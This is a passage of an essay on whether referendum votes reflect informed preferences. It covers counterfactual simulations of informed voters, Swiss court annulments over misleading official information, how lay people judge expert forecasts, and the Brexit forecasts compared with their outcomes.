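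That paper (2019) estimates what vote shares would be if voters had complete information. It does this without measuring what voters know, though it relies on a model of how they choose.

Modellers also have to decide what to hold constant. They must hold enough constant to be simulating the same people, but let some attitudes vary so that people can change their minds. Ahlstrom-Vij's smallest estimate comes from the model that fixed how authoritarian each respondent was. He doubts that this should be fixed, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether someone becomes authoritarian. Data cannot settle how much a person's outlook could change before the informed voter was a different person.

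In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon follows the same voters over time. He matched Americans who were alike at the start of a campaign and compared those whose level of information changed with those whose level stayed the same. Their voting intentions differed in September, but the difference had vanished by election day. In Mexico in 2000, it persisted. Sekhon argues that campaigns in established democracies give inattentive people enough cues to vote like better-informed voters. He does not claim that either group votes well, since both may make the same mistakes. Referendums may also offer weaker cues than elections, particularly when they split the parties.

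Sekhon thinks we can estimate how one voter would have behaved with better information, but that nobody knows how to do this for everyone at once, because a fully informed electorate would change how candidates, parties and the media behave. In the imagined province, campaigners who faced a million voters worried about the hospital might have promised another way to pay for it, but the simulation would still predict votes on the original proposal.

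A vote can also pass the counterfactual test for a bad reason. Ahlstrom-Vij (2021), in *Do we live in a "Post-Truth" era?*, found that information effects in the United States shrank between 2004 and 2016 on immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples. He takes this as evidence that facts had come to matter less to people's preferences. If voters are so loyal to their side that no fact would move them, correcting their beliefs wouldn't change their vote, and they pass the test however little they know. A soft paternalist might accept that, because such voters would have made the same choice anyway, but it would be odd to call their decision informed.

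### Asking people after they have learned

Deliberative polls use real voters instead of simulated ones. In political scientist James Fishkin's design, organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give the participants high-quality information about the issue, and then survey them again. Participants can ask questions and change their minds for reasons no modeller anticipated.

Althaus doubts that this makes them fully informed. He thinks being informed also involves habits of thought and background knowledge that help people make sense of new facts, and that nobody acquires these in a couple of days. His objection has less force against soft paternalism, which requires only that people understand the danger in front of them, as Mill's traveller can understand that a bridge is unsafe without studying engineering.

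Sample size is a more practical problem. If the province invited 400 voters and 52% of them favoured abolition after studying it, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the poll would not show which side an informed province would have chosen. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 people. A smaller deliberative poll could still detect a large error, but it could not establish which side should have won a close vote.

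### Enacting the simulated result

If a simulation could establish what an informed people would choose, a government might simply enact that choice. The philosopher Jason Brennan briefly discusses such a system in *Against Democracy* (2016). He calls it "government by simulated oracle" and classes it as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Lopez Guerra (2021) also treats it as epistocratic and compares it with his own proposal, in which a lottery picks a group of citizens who may vote only after a process designed to make them competent.

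Ahlstrom-Vij has worked out a similar system in more detail. Everyone would state a preference and take a knowledge test, and a statistical model, or the average of several, would determine the result from the answers. No one would lose the right to vote. He considers the system democratic. If democracy by definition requires voting, he replies, "so much the worse for 'democracy'". He argues that our real preferences are our informed ones, and that voting is valuable mainly as a means of getting government to follow them.

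Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen give an example of a vote that does not reflect what people want. Suppose we care about the environment and choose policy A over policy B, but we have mixed up their effects, and A is the one that will do the damage. Once we found out, we would deny that we had ever wanted A. They add that privileged people tend to be better informed, so a government that takes votes at face value serves them better than it serves the poor. Even so, they propose using simulations only to diagnose whether a result reflects what people want, and leave the decision to politicians.

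Feinberg's man with the arsenic had also confused two things, and a bystander who snatched it from him would not be overriding his choice. But the bystander would then tell him what it was and let him decide what to put on his eggs. A government that enacts a simulated result does not give voters the chance to decide again once they are informed. Suppose the simulation had shown that an informed province would keep its tax, and the government kept it. The 540,000 people who voted for abolition would not have changed their minds. The government would have acted on a prediction that they would, and even a correct prediction of what people would decide is not a decision they have made. Similarly, an officer who is certain that the traveller would rather take the ferry should still tell him about the bridge and let him buy his own ticket.

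Ahlstrom-Vij could reply that the outcome is the same either way. If the simulation is right and voters would accept the facts, the government can tell them and let them vote again, and the simulation has saved only time and expense. But Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen acknowledge that people may reject a true claim because of their loyalties, and that a simulation predicts what people would do if they knew the claim was true, not if someone told them so. If voters did reject the facts, a second vote would go the same way as the first. If the government followed the simulation anyway, it would be imposing a policy that the people had rejected twice, the second time after a warning.

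The objection is weaker if the people adopted the system themselves. A province that had voted to let a model correct its referendums would be binding itself in advance, as Odysseus did at the mast, and the model's results would come from a procedure the province had chosen. But the province would have to understand what it was giving up and be able to take it back by an ordinary vote that no model corrected.

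## How Swiss courts treat votes taken on wrong official information

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court can annul a popular vote when officials have misinformed the voters, and it does not have to predict how better-informed voters would have chosen. Its authority comes from article 34 of the constitution, which protects citizens' freedom to form an opinion. In *1C_338/2018* (2019), a ruling on a tax vote, the court took this to mean that a result may stand only if it faithfully and reliably expresses the voters' free will. Wrong official information is therefore a defect in the vote itself, as a miscount would be.

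In another case, the Bundesgericht held that officials may recommend how to vote, but that what they tell voters must be objective, transparent and proportionate. A statute in force since 2009 puts similar duties on the national government, which sends voters an explanatory booklet before each national vote. The parliamentary committee that proposed the statute added that the government must present uncertainties as uncertainties.

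The constitution generally shields the government's acts from the court, so citizens cannot appeal against the booklet directly and can only challenge the overall state of information before the vote. The judges then ask whether voters could form a sufficiently concrete and reliable opinion from everything politicians and the media had told them. This is close to Dahl's procedural test, since it concerns what voters could have learned rather than what they actually knew. An official error weighs most when only the administration has the data, because no newspaper or opposing party can check the claim. A falsehood that opponents could have exposed during the campaign is a much weaker ground for appeal.

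### The marriage-tax vote of 2016

Some married couples in Switzerland pay more federal income tax than unmarried couples with the same earnings. The Christian Democratic People's Party, or CVP, tried to end this "marriage penalty" through a popular initiative, a proposal from citizens to amend the constitution. The amendment would also have defined marriage as a lasting union between a man and a woman. To pass, it needed a majority of both voters and cantons, Switzerland's states.

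The government recommended rejection. In its booklet, it said that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-income couples and "many" retired ones, and that abolishing it would cost between 1.2 and 2.3 billion francs a year. On 28 February 2016, the initiative won the cantons by 16½ to 6½ (some cantons count as half), but 50.8% of voters rejected it, a margin of 55,072 votes out of nearly 3.3 million.

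In June 2018, the government announced that the penalty affected about 454,000 two-income couples. The tax administration had left couples with children out of its earlier count of 80,000 but included them in its cost estimate, so the booklet gave the whole cost of the reform but only a fraction of the people who would benefit. A voter who divided 1.2 billion francs by 80,000 couples would have got 15,000 francs per couple, compared with about 2,600 for 454,000 couples. Both calculations leave out the roughly 250,000 retired couples.

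Claude Béglé, a citizen who had voted for the initiative, appealed three days after the announcement. The government replied that the new figure came from newer data and a different method, and that it had only ever had estimates for these couples, not direct statistics. The judges thought this made matters worse, because the booklet had stated the figure as a fact without telling voters that it was an estimate or that it rested on data from 2001. The word "about" suggested rounding, not that the true number might be more than five times as high. The judges held that if no reliable number existed, the government should have said so or given none.

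On 10 April 2019, the court annulled the vote. According to SwissCommunity, this was the first time anyone had annulled a national referendum result since the modern Swiss state was founded in 1848.

### "Could have" and "would have"

When someone appeals before a vote or soon after it, the court annuls the result if the violation was serious and could have affected the outcome. It lets the result stand if a different outcome was only a remote possibility. The requirements for annulment are stricter when an error comes to light years later. The judges then also consider legal certainty (people's need to rely on the law as it stands) and that nobody can repeat an old vote under the same conditions.

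An appellant does not have to prove that the error changed the result. Seferovic (2013), in *Die Kassation von mangelhaften Volksabstimmungen auf Bundesebene*, explains that when officials lose a known number of ballots, the court can compare that number with the margin. The effect of false information usually cannot be counted, so the court asks whether the error was substantial and might have influenced the result. The margin has become by far the most important criterion in that assessment.

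The Swiss test requires only that correctly informed voters might have accepted the initiative, whereas the counterfactual test requires that they would have. The initiative would have passed if 27,537 people, about one No voter in sixty, had switched to Yes. A very small effect of the wrong figure would therefore have been enough to change the result, though this does not show that it did. A simulation would hardly have settled that question, because estimates for the British referendum of 2016 differed by eight percentage points and the gap between Yes and No here was under two.

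The government cited a survey taken after the vote, in which the narrow definition of marriage was the most important reason for voting No. This suggests that many opponents would have rejected the initiative whatever the number of couples affected. The judges noted that the same survey found strong support in both camps for the claim that the tax was unfair to married couples. They also said that nobody could determine which argument had persuaded each voter, and they refused to take the survey into account.

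That refusal went too far. A survey cannot establish each voter's motive, but it can provide evidence for one explanation of the result over another. A court that ignores such evidence may annul votes whose results would have been the same with correct information. The low standard of proof is easier to defend if annulment leads to a second vote. Feinberg's policeman may stop John Doe on the presumption that he does not mean what he is doing, because Doe can still prove otherwise. Likewise, voters who really did want to reject the initiative could do so again, knowing the correct number.

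### Laws already in force

The court had faced a similar problem once before. In February 2008, voters narrowly accepted a reform that cut corporate taxes, by 938,744 votes to 918,990. In the booklet, the government estimated the losses at about 83 million francs for the federal government and at most 850 million for the cantons, without saying over what period. Opponents had warned of losses of up to 2 billion francs, but the government replied that the effects would be small compared with the federal budget. In March 2011, it raised its estimate to between 4 and 6 billion francs over ten years.

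By then, the deadline for an ordinary appeal had long passed, since voters have only three days after a canton publishes its result. The Bundesgericht held that it could still review the vote. It thought it would be indefensible to ignore massive irregularities merely because they had come to light after such a short deadline. On the merits, Seferovic reports, the judges objected that the government had not told voters it could not reliably estimate some of the losses, not simply that the forecast was wrong. This omission violated the voters' freedom to form an opinion.

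The judges nevertheless let the vote stand. Companies had already made arrangements under the new law, and the judges thought undoing them would be a gross breach of good faith. Protecting only existing arrangements would have left companies that had acted early with an advantage that others could no longer get. The business federation economiesuisse (2011) welcomed the decision, noting that several companies had moved to Switzerland because they trusted that the reform would take effect.

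Seferovic finds this unconvincing. The court had never recognised a general right to have the law stay as it is, and he thinks it odd to do so first for a law passed in a defective vote. He believes the judges would have had to annul a cantonal vote with the same defects. He also criticises Swiss legal writers who say that repeating votes strains citizens' trust in democracy. He calls their concern paternalistic because they seem to assume that citizens cannot be expected to face the fact that the decision might have gone the other way. A soft paternalist should agree with him, because sparing people a second vote does not make the first one better informed.

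His own proposal follows the court's treatment of a Zurich tax law in the 1980s. The judges annulled that law because the vote on it was defective, but left it in force until voters could decide again. Under his proposal, companies would have known which rules applied in the meantime, and voters would have had the final say. A company deciding whether to move to Switzerland would still have had to guess the result of the new vote, but that uncertainty would have lasted only months. Voters would not have had to live indefinitely with a law they might never have accepted.

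### The pension vote of 2022

In September 2022, voters approved two measures to finance state pensions. A rise in value added tax won 55.1% of the vote, and a law that raised women's pension age to match men's won only 50.5%. Neither could take effect unless both passed. The booklet said that the pension system needed about 18.5 billion francs over the next ten years. In August 2024, the social insurance office announced that it had found two faulty formulas in its software and had been overestimating future spending.

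In *1C_487/2024 et autres* (2024), the Bundesgericht refused a request by the Green Party and several women politicians to annul the vote on the pension age. Three new models, using the data available in 2022, had put the funding need at 10, 10 and 20 billion francs, so the booklet might have overstated it by 8.5 billion or understated it by 1.5 billion. Unlike the marriage-tax figure, which had misstated a fact, this figure was a forecast, and voters are expected to know that forecasts are uncertain. The error was also smaller, a factor of at most 1.85, compared with more than five and, by the court's reckoning, more than ten for the earlier figures.

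The judges called the error minor because 8.5 billion francs over ten years is less than 2% of annual pension spending. But it is 46% of the shortfall announced to voters, and more than the 4.9 billion that the new pension law was supposed to save. If the pension system really needed 10 billion, the tax rise alone would have covered it, since the government expected it to bring in 12.4 billion. Voters could not choose the tax rise without the higher pension age, but many might have judged the package differently if they had known this. The judges had a stronger argument when they cited the differences between the models, since one of the three put the need even higher than the booklet had.

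They also criticised the booklet for giving a single figure with only the word "about" to indicate doubt. The government had made the same mistake in 2016, and the court had explained in 2019 why the word was not enough. Officials had evidently not learned from the annulment how to describe uncertainty properly.

Legal certainty counted against the appeal as well. Shops were already charging the higher tax, some people had arranged their retirement under the new rules, and voters had since decided other pension questions on the assumption that the reform was in force. The judges therefore did not decide whether the voters' freedom had been seriously violated.

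The court annulled only one of the three results, the rejection. It said in 2019 that legal certainty mattered less because the vote had not created any law that people relied on. This reasoning makes sense for a court, but it protects voters least when wrong information has led them to adopt a harmful policy, the case that most concerns a soft paternalist. Officials took from just under two years to just over three to correct the figures, long enough for people to rearrange their affairs around a new law. Seferovic's proposal would reduce this imbalance.

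### Endless appeals, and a vote that nobody repeated

If a wrong figure can undo a vote, the losing side has a reason to look for one. In all three cases, the appeals came from the losing side. Even a failed appeal can do damage. Meyer (2024), in *Justizmässiger Politbasar*, accused the court of needlessly adding to public anger by how it handled the pension appeals.

So far, though, such cases have been rare at the national level. When the court decided the pension case, it counted only two earlier retrospective reviews of national votes, and it has annulled one result out of the three. Its conditions exclude most complaints. The irregularity must be grave, and the facts must have existed at the time of the vote but been impossible for the appellant to raise then. An honest forecast that later proves wrong is not enough. The court has not set a final deadline, although it once mentioned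 ten years as a possibility. The Conseil fédéral, Switzerland's government, has drafted a rule that would require citizens to appeal within five days of learning about an irregularity. A losing party could then no longer delay a complaint for tactical reasons, though it could still make one when an old error comes to light.

Defenders of annulment can also reply that it returns the question to the voters rather than handing the decision to judges. Some voters would have died and others come of age since the first vote, but the people would decide again with better information. In the marriage-tax case, however, no second vote took place.

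In June 2019, the government revoked its confirmation of the 2016 result. It then gave parliament the new estimates in connection with a pending tax bill, but both chambers sent the bill back. On 4 February 2020, the initiative's committee withdrew it. SwissCommunity had reported after the annulment that the CVP did not want another vote, because its members disagreed about the definition of marriage and hoped to abolish the penalty by other means.

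Several citizens went to court to demand the second vote. The Bundesgericht rejected their appeals in *1C_105/2020 / 1C_129/2020* (2020). By law, a committee may withdraw its initiative until the government sets a date for the vote, and the annulment had reopened that period. The government argued that the right of withdrawal exists to avoid pointless votes when circumstances have changed, which is likely after so many years. That is a good reason to let a committee drop a proposal it no longer supports. But the annulment therefore returned the question to the committee first, and the 3.3 million people who had voted in 2016 never got to vote on it again with the correct figure.

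The dispute over how to tax married couples continued without them. Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, lists a later popular initiative to tax everyone individually, whatever their marital status. 1815.ch's *Nein zur Abschaffung der Heiratsstrafe*, a news report from the day of the 2016 vote, noted that the rejected amendment was meant to rule out individual taxation.

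## Rejecting an expert forecast: disagreement or ignorance

The Swiss judges left the pension reform in force partly because they expected voters to know that forecasts are uncertain. A voter who knows this may decide not to believe a forecast, and his ballot then looks just like that of a voter who never heard it. People may vote against a forecast for at least four reasons: they don't know about it, they have grounds for disbelieving it, they believe it but care more about what the proposal offers, or they refuse to consider it. Feinberg's rule clearly protects voters who know the likely loss and accept it, but its implications for the rest are less clear.

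### Three identical votes

Suppose economists forecast an 80% chance that a proposal will cut everyone's income by 5%, and a 20% chance that it will leave incomes alone. The expected loss is 80% of 5%, or 4%. Ann, Ben and Clare each vote yes if they expect to lose less than they would pay for the proposal's benefits.

Ann would pay 5% of her income for the proposal. She believes the forecast, so she expects to lose 4%, which seems fair to her. Ben would pay 3%. He has read the forecast but thinks the chance of the loss is only 50%, so he expects to lose 2.5%. Clare would pay 1%. She never heard the forecast and assumes the proposal is free.

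| | Would pay | Chance of the loss, in the voter's view | Expected loss, in the voter's view | Vote | Vote if the voter believed the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 80% | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 3% | 50% | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| Clare | 1% | 0% | 0% | Yes | No |

These voters cast identical ballots. The counterfactual test, which asks how people would vote if correctly informed, gives a clear answer for two of them: Ann would vote the same way and Clare would not. Ben's case depends on what "informed" means. He already knows what the economists concluded, so he is informed if knowing is enough. If he must also believe them, a simulation would raise his estimate from 50% to 80% and change his vote from yes to no.

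Feinberg would have the state believe Richard Roe's doctor rather than Roe about the drug, but this supports the stricter reading less than it might seem to. A doctor can usually point to patients who took the same drug, while economists may be forecasting the effects of something no country has tried. Ben could be right that the economists are overconfident. Even if incomes fall, this will not prove him wrong, because he thought a fall as likely as not.

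Dan, like Clare, would pay only 1%, but he turns off the radio whenever the forecast comes on. Mill's defence of labels on poison suggests that Dan's refusal to listen should not count as accepting the loss. But if he ignores the economists because they have misled him before, he is closer to Ben than to Clare. Whether either man is being reasonable depends on how well a non-economist can judge economists.

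### Goldman and Anderson on judging experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a lay person who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little about the subject to rely on his own opinion of it. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that he might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications
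- their interests and biases
- their track records

When two experts disagree, their arguments are less useful to a lay person than they seem, because he can rarely check the premises. But he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warned that this inference is delicate, since a practised debater can seem better informed than he is.

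Numbers can mislead as well. Suppose a forecaster predicts a loss in 80% of the cases where one would occur and in 20% of the cases where none would. A voter who thought a loss as likely as not should raise his estimate to 80% after hearing this forecaster predict one. If a second forecaster, equally good and working independently, predicts the same, the voter should go up to about 94%. If the second forecaster simply repeats whatever the first one says, the voter should stay at 80%. Goldman showed that a second opinion adds weight only if

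P(second agrees | first predicts a loss, and is right) > P(second agrees | first predicts a loss, and is wrong).

Ten institutes that feed the same assumptions into the same model barely meet this condition, so a voter should not count their forecasts as ten separate pieces of evidence. Conversely, Dellsén argues that some dissent among experts can give lay people more reason to believe the majority view.

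Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date next century, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone whose predictions of this kind repeatedly come true must know something the rest of us do not.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, applied the same problem to democracy, arguing that citizens do not need to understand the science behind a policy if they can tell which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. She argued that they should judge a scientist's expertise, giving most weight to people who do research in the field, and judge honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, selective use of data and misrepresentation of opponents. They should also ask whether the scientist answers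 criticism. If a man says that there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of them leading to modern whales, and then repeats his claim, a listener who knows no biology can see that he hasn't answered the criticism.

Anderson's last criterion is consensus. Lay people should suspend judgment until a large and varied majority of trustworthy experts agree, and then accept the consensus despite a few dissenters. She argued that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser could apply these criteria to global warming. Such a person would quickly find a survey of peer-reviewed papers on climate science in which three-quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it.

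Her advice is harder to follow for an economic forecast. Economists may agree that a tariff will make people poorer without agreeing on how much. Ben should then accept that a loss is likely, but he is freer to doubt the 5% figure. He also can't really suspend judgment, because he has to vote by a fixed date, and in voting he will treat the loss as more or less probable.

Some philosophers think both accounts expect too much of lay people. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that judging experts by such signs reliably leads lay people to better-justified conclusions. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims* argues that experts should carry more of the burden because they are better placed to do so. That seems fair to Clare and Ben, who are busy with their own jobs. If economists want voters to judge them on their records and assumptions, they should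 publish both in a form that voters can use.

### When distrust is reasonable

A poor track record is a good reason to distrust a forecaster, but an economist's record is much harder to check than an astronomer's, because nobody observes what incomes would have been if a vote had gone the other way. Voters can check an institution's annual growth forecasts, though these are weaker evidence of how well it can predict the effects of a single large change. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. This would not justify Ben's 50%, because Ben is a novice too. If neither he nor the economists can foresee the effects, he would do better to look at what happened in other countries that tried something similar.

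A voter can more easily find out about conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may have arisen because companies chose to study their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify suspicion. A voter may reasonably discount a forecast from a finance ministry whose minister is campaigning for a no vote. The voter should then discount the yes campaign's figures too, and look for someone with less at stake. A bias shared by a whole profession is much harder to detect, because its members will confirm one another's conclusions.

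Value judgments can also be a reason for distrust, but it matters whether the voter doubts what the expert reports or what he advises. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) draws this distinction and describes a woman with breast cancer who accepts everything her doctor tells her about the disease. She doubts his recommendation of surgery, radiation and chemotherapy because she has just gone back to work after a divorce, and he may not understand how much that matters to her. She is right to use different standards, because his medical degree is evidence that he understands tumours but not that he understands her priorities.

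Ann can treat economists in the same way, believing their forecast while ignoring their advice to vote no. Bennett adds that when experts belong to a different social class from the people they advise, agreement among them may even deepen the public's distrust, because it suggests that they share the outlook of their class. But a shared class outlook is mainly a reason to reject the experts' advice. If a voter thinks economists don't care about towns like his, that gives him little reason to think a fall in income is any less likely.

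Values sometimes affect the forecast itself. Bennett discusses epidemiologists who must decide whether overestimating infections is worse than underestimating them, which they cannot determine from the data. An economist who fears missing a slump more than raising a false alarm may likewise choose gloomier assumptions, and a voter who knows this can adjust for it. The voter may also object to what the economist chose to measure. A 5% fall in average income could mean that everyone loses 5% or that a few people lose a great deal.

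The last ground for distrust is that the model may be wrong. The Swiss pension models produced different results from the same data. Suppose Ben thinks the economists' model has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, the chance of the loss is 80%, and if it isn't, he would guess 20%. His overall estimate is therefore 50%, which is the figure he voted on. He would change his vote if he thought the loss more than 60% likely, which would require him to be more than two-thirds confident in the model. Ben can therefore reject the economists' forecast just by being somewhat less sure of their model than they are.

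### What Leave voters said they would pay

Surveys taken after the 2016 British referendum give some idea of how many real voters resembled Ann. Official and independent economists had warned that leaving the European Union would make the country poorer. Kaufmann (2016), in *Hard Brexit only if it's free*, reports that in August 2016 YouGov asked more than 1,500 people how much they would pay to reduce migration from the EU. Net migration was then about 185,000 a year. Respondents could pay nothing and leave it unchanged, or give up 1% of their income for each reduction of 35,000, up to 5% to bring it down to zero.

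Among Leave voters, 30% said they would pay nothing to lower migration, more than half would pay at least 3%, and more than a third would pay the full 5%. Kaufmann cites economists' claims that access to the EU's single market was worth 4% of national income by 2030, so this last group said they would give up more than that for lower migration alone. We cannot conclude that the 30% who would pay nothing were ignorant of the cost, as Clare was. Some may have cared more about who makes British laws, which the survey did not ask them to put a price on, and others may have disbelieved the forecasts.

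A better-known YouGov survey left out the numbers. It questioned almost 5,000 adults in July 2017, according to the Intergenerational Foundation, and asked Leave voters whether they would accept "significant damage to the British economy" in order to leave the EU. *The 'extremists' on both sides of the Brexit debate* (Smith, 2017) reports that 61% said yes, 20% said no and 19% didn't know. When asked whether they would accept losing their own job or a family member losing theirs, 39% said yes and 38% said no. Willingness to accept these losses rose steadily with age. Among Leave voters aged 18 to 24, 46% would accept the economic damage and 25% the job loss, compared with 71% and 50% of those over 65.

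When asked the same questions about staying in the EU, 34% of Remain voters said they would accept significant damage to the economy, and 18% said they would accept a job loss in the family.

The drop from 61% to 39% suggests that many Leave voters were weighing costs and not just declaring loyalty. But "significant damage" could mean a 1% fall in income to one person and a 10% fall to another, so the answers do not show who would have accepted the loss that economists forecast. Some of the people over 65 may also have been accepting a loss that would fall mostly on others, since many no longer had a job to lose. And some respondents were probably venting. Nearly one in five Remain voters said significant damage after leaving would be worth it to teach Leave politicians and voters a lesson.

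### Reasons found after the vote

Both surveys came after the referendum, so respondents may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people reason toward a conclusion they already want. A Leave voter who had never heard a forecast in June 2016 could have sincerely said a year later that he had always known leaving would do some harm.

Sorace and Hobolt (2020), in *A Tale of Two Peoples*, found good evidence that the vote itself changed how people saw the economy. They used a panel survey of about 30,000 people in each of 14 rounds and controlled for party support. Before the referendum, Leave and Remain supporters did not differ significantly in their ratings of the economy. Afterwards, Remain supporters became more pessimistic, while Leave supporters stayed fairly optimistic. The effect was stronger among voters than among non-voters.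 Sorace and Hobolt attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with something they have done. On this account, people change their view of a vote's consequences because they cannot undo the vote.

In July 2018, the same researchers ran an experiment with YouGov, asking people to rank Britain's growth among 34 developed countries. *Brexit identities play a role in how people view the economy* (Hobolt and Sorace, 2018) reports that Leave voters on average ranked Britain 15th and Remain voters 18th. The gap widened when the researchers reminded people of the referendum before asking. Giving both sides the same facts about the economy did not bring their views closer together.

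These findings are a good reason not to rely on what voters say about their motives a year later. They are weaker evidence that people voted irrationally. The two sides saw the economy similarly until the result came in, so a distorted view of its current state cannot explain how they voted. Most of the later change was among Remain supporters, who were more likely to have believed the forecasts. But the researchers measured views of the current economy, and people may already have been biased about its future.

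Anderson describes an experiment that found evidence of such bias on another subject. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate experts. When an expert called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When an expert called it a low risk, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did. The credentials were equally good in both cases, so people were evidently judging the expert by his conclusion.

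It can be rational to think less of an expert because of what he claims. If a man with an excellent degree tells us that the moon is hollow, we should trust his judgment less. But someone who responds this way to every unwelcome forecast can never learn from one.

Motivated reasoning is a bigger problem for Ben than for Ann. She would vote yes even if she believed the economists completely, so she has no need to reject the forecast. Ben's vote depends on his estimate, and he may have settled on 50% because he wanted to vote yes. But people who want to reject a forecast sometimes find real faults in it, so we have to look at Ben's grounds as well as his wishes to know whether his doubt is reasonable.

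### Signs of a reasoned rejection

The most useful evidence comes from before the vote. An interviewer could ask people what the economists forecast, how likely they think the loss is, and how much income they would give up for what the proposal offers. Clare would not know the forecast. Ben would give a lower probability than the economists, and Ann would give up more income than the expected loss. These answers could still be biased, but people would not yet be defending a vote they had cast.

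If someone like Ann can say how large a loss would be too much, she has probably weighed the loss. A person who says that no loss would change his mind may also be sincere, since people have risked far more than their income for national independence. But an interviewer would find it hard to tell him apart from someone who has refused to think about the loss.

In Ben's case, we should look for a specific complaint, such as an earlier failed forecast or an assumption he finds implausible, and for some idea of what would raise his estimate. He should also apply the same standard to forecasts he likes. Researchers could test this by telling half of a sample that an institute predicts a loss from the proposal, and telling the other half that the same institute, using the same methods, predicts a gain. If supporters of the proposal trust the institute only when it predicts a gain, their distrust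 has little to do with its methods.

Researchers could run a similar experiment to learn about a whole electorate. They would tell randomly chosen groups of voters that the forecast loss is 1%, 5% or 10% and ask how they would vote. If support falls as the loss grows, at least some voters are taking the loss into account. If support stays the same, supporters may want the proposal even with a 10% loss, or they may not believe the figures or be paying attention to them. The researchers would have to ask supporters which explanation applies.

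## Referendums decided against expert warnings, and what followed

Once a vote has taken effect, people can check whether the experts were right by comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way. The estimate is needed because incomes can rise even after a harmful decision, just by less than they otherwise would have. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) reports that British GDP per head rose by 4% between the 2016 referendum and early 2025. If it would otherwise have risen by 13%, the 4% rise leaves it 8% lower than it would have been.

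The verdict also depends on the time horizon. A currency can fall overnight, but a firm may take years to move a factory, so the same forecaster can be wrong about the first two years and right about the first ten. It depends, too, on what the voters wanted. If they knowingly gave up some income for lower immigration, their decision was not a mistake just because they lost the income, though it might have been if immigration did not fall. Even then, luck affects the outcome, so a decision that turned out well was not necessarily a good one.

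### The recession that did not come

A month before the British referendum, HM Treasury (2016) forecast that a vote to leave the European Union would push the economy into recession. It expected firms and households to put off spending because the future was uncertain, while investors demanded higher returns for lending to Britain and businesses started cutting back in anticipation of lower trade.

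In the milder of the Treasury's two scenarios, the economy would shrink for four quarters in a row. After two years, GDP would be 3.6% lower than if Britain had voted to remain. At the worst point, about 520,000 more people would be out of work, house prices would be 10% lower and the pound 12% weaker. In the severe scenario, GDP would be 6% lower and unemployment would rise by 820,000.

No recession followed the Brexit vote, and unemployment fell. AJ Bell's *10 years on, how accurate were the Treasury's worst-case scenarios for Brexit?* notes that the economy, jobs and housing did better than expected immediately afterwards, though the pound has never regained its earlier value against the dollar or the euro. After the vote, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, predicted the size of the economy at the end of 2018 to within 0.1%. The Treasury's error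 was about 25 times larger, according to The News International's *Politics is failing on Brexit economics*. Economists for Free Trade, a pro-Brexit lobby group, was wrong by about as much in the opposite direction.

The Treasury was clearly wrong to predict a recession, but its forecast of a 3.6% loss is harder to judge. That figure was a comparison with a Britain that had voted to remain, which nobody could observe. Benjamin Born and colleagues, whose work Bloom and colleagues cite, estimated that the vote had reduced Britain's output by 1.7% to 2.5% by 2018. If so, the Treasury's figure was 1.4 to 2.1 times the actual loss, but the vote still caused a loss, which continuing growth hid.

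Part of the error arose because the Treasury's economists held monetary policy fixed in both scenarios, whereas the Bank of England eased it after the vote. The economists stated this assumption in the document, and Charles Bean, the former central banker who reviewed their work, mentioned "many uncertainties". But George Osborne, the chancellor, who was campaigning to remain, wrote in his foreword that the document "provides the facts". Swiss judges objected to much the same practice of presenting uncertain estimates as fact in the marriage-tax booklet.

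### The long-run cost of Brexit

The Treasury's long-run forecast has held up much better. In April 2016, the Treasury estimated that leaving would make Britain permanently poorer by £4,300 per household by 2030, or about 6% of GDP. Most other economists also expected a lasting loss, and Leiser (2026) puts most of their central estimates at around 4% to 6%. A few expected a gain. According to Naked Capitalism's *Lousy Experts* (2016), the group Economists for Brexit predicted that incomes would rise by about 4% by 2030.

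Bloom and colleagues estimated the actual effect in two ways. They first compared Britain with up to 33 other countries, assuming it would have kept pace with them if it had voted to remain. Because the result depends on how much weight each country gets, they tried five sets of weights. One set, called a synthetic control, was chosen so that the weighted average of the other countries matched Britain as closely as possible before the referendum. By early 2025, British GDP per head was 6% to 10% lower than the comparison, depending on the weights, and 8% lower on average.

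They then compared about 7,000 firms within Britain, measuring each firm's exposure to the EU before the vote through its exports, imports, workers, regulations, directors and ownership. Investment, employment and productivity had been growing faster in the more exposed firms, but after the vote they lost ground. Investment at a firm with average exposure grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have with no exposure. Adding up such effects across the economy, they estimated a loss of 6% of GDP by 2023–24.

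Comparing countries cannot fully separate the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic or of differences in government policy. Comparing firms largely avoids this problem, because the firms that suffered most from Covid were not the ones most exposed to the EU. But it assumes that firms without direct ties to the EU lost nothing, so it misses the losses of, for example, a café whose customers worked at a factory that cut jobs. The two methods have very different weaknesses but give similar estimates, which is reassuring.

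Bloom and colleagues also list estimates by Born, by John Springford and by Eleonora Alabrese and colleagues, all of whom used synthetic controls or similar methods.

| Estimate | Measured up to | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|
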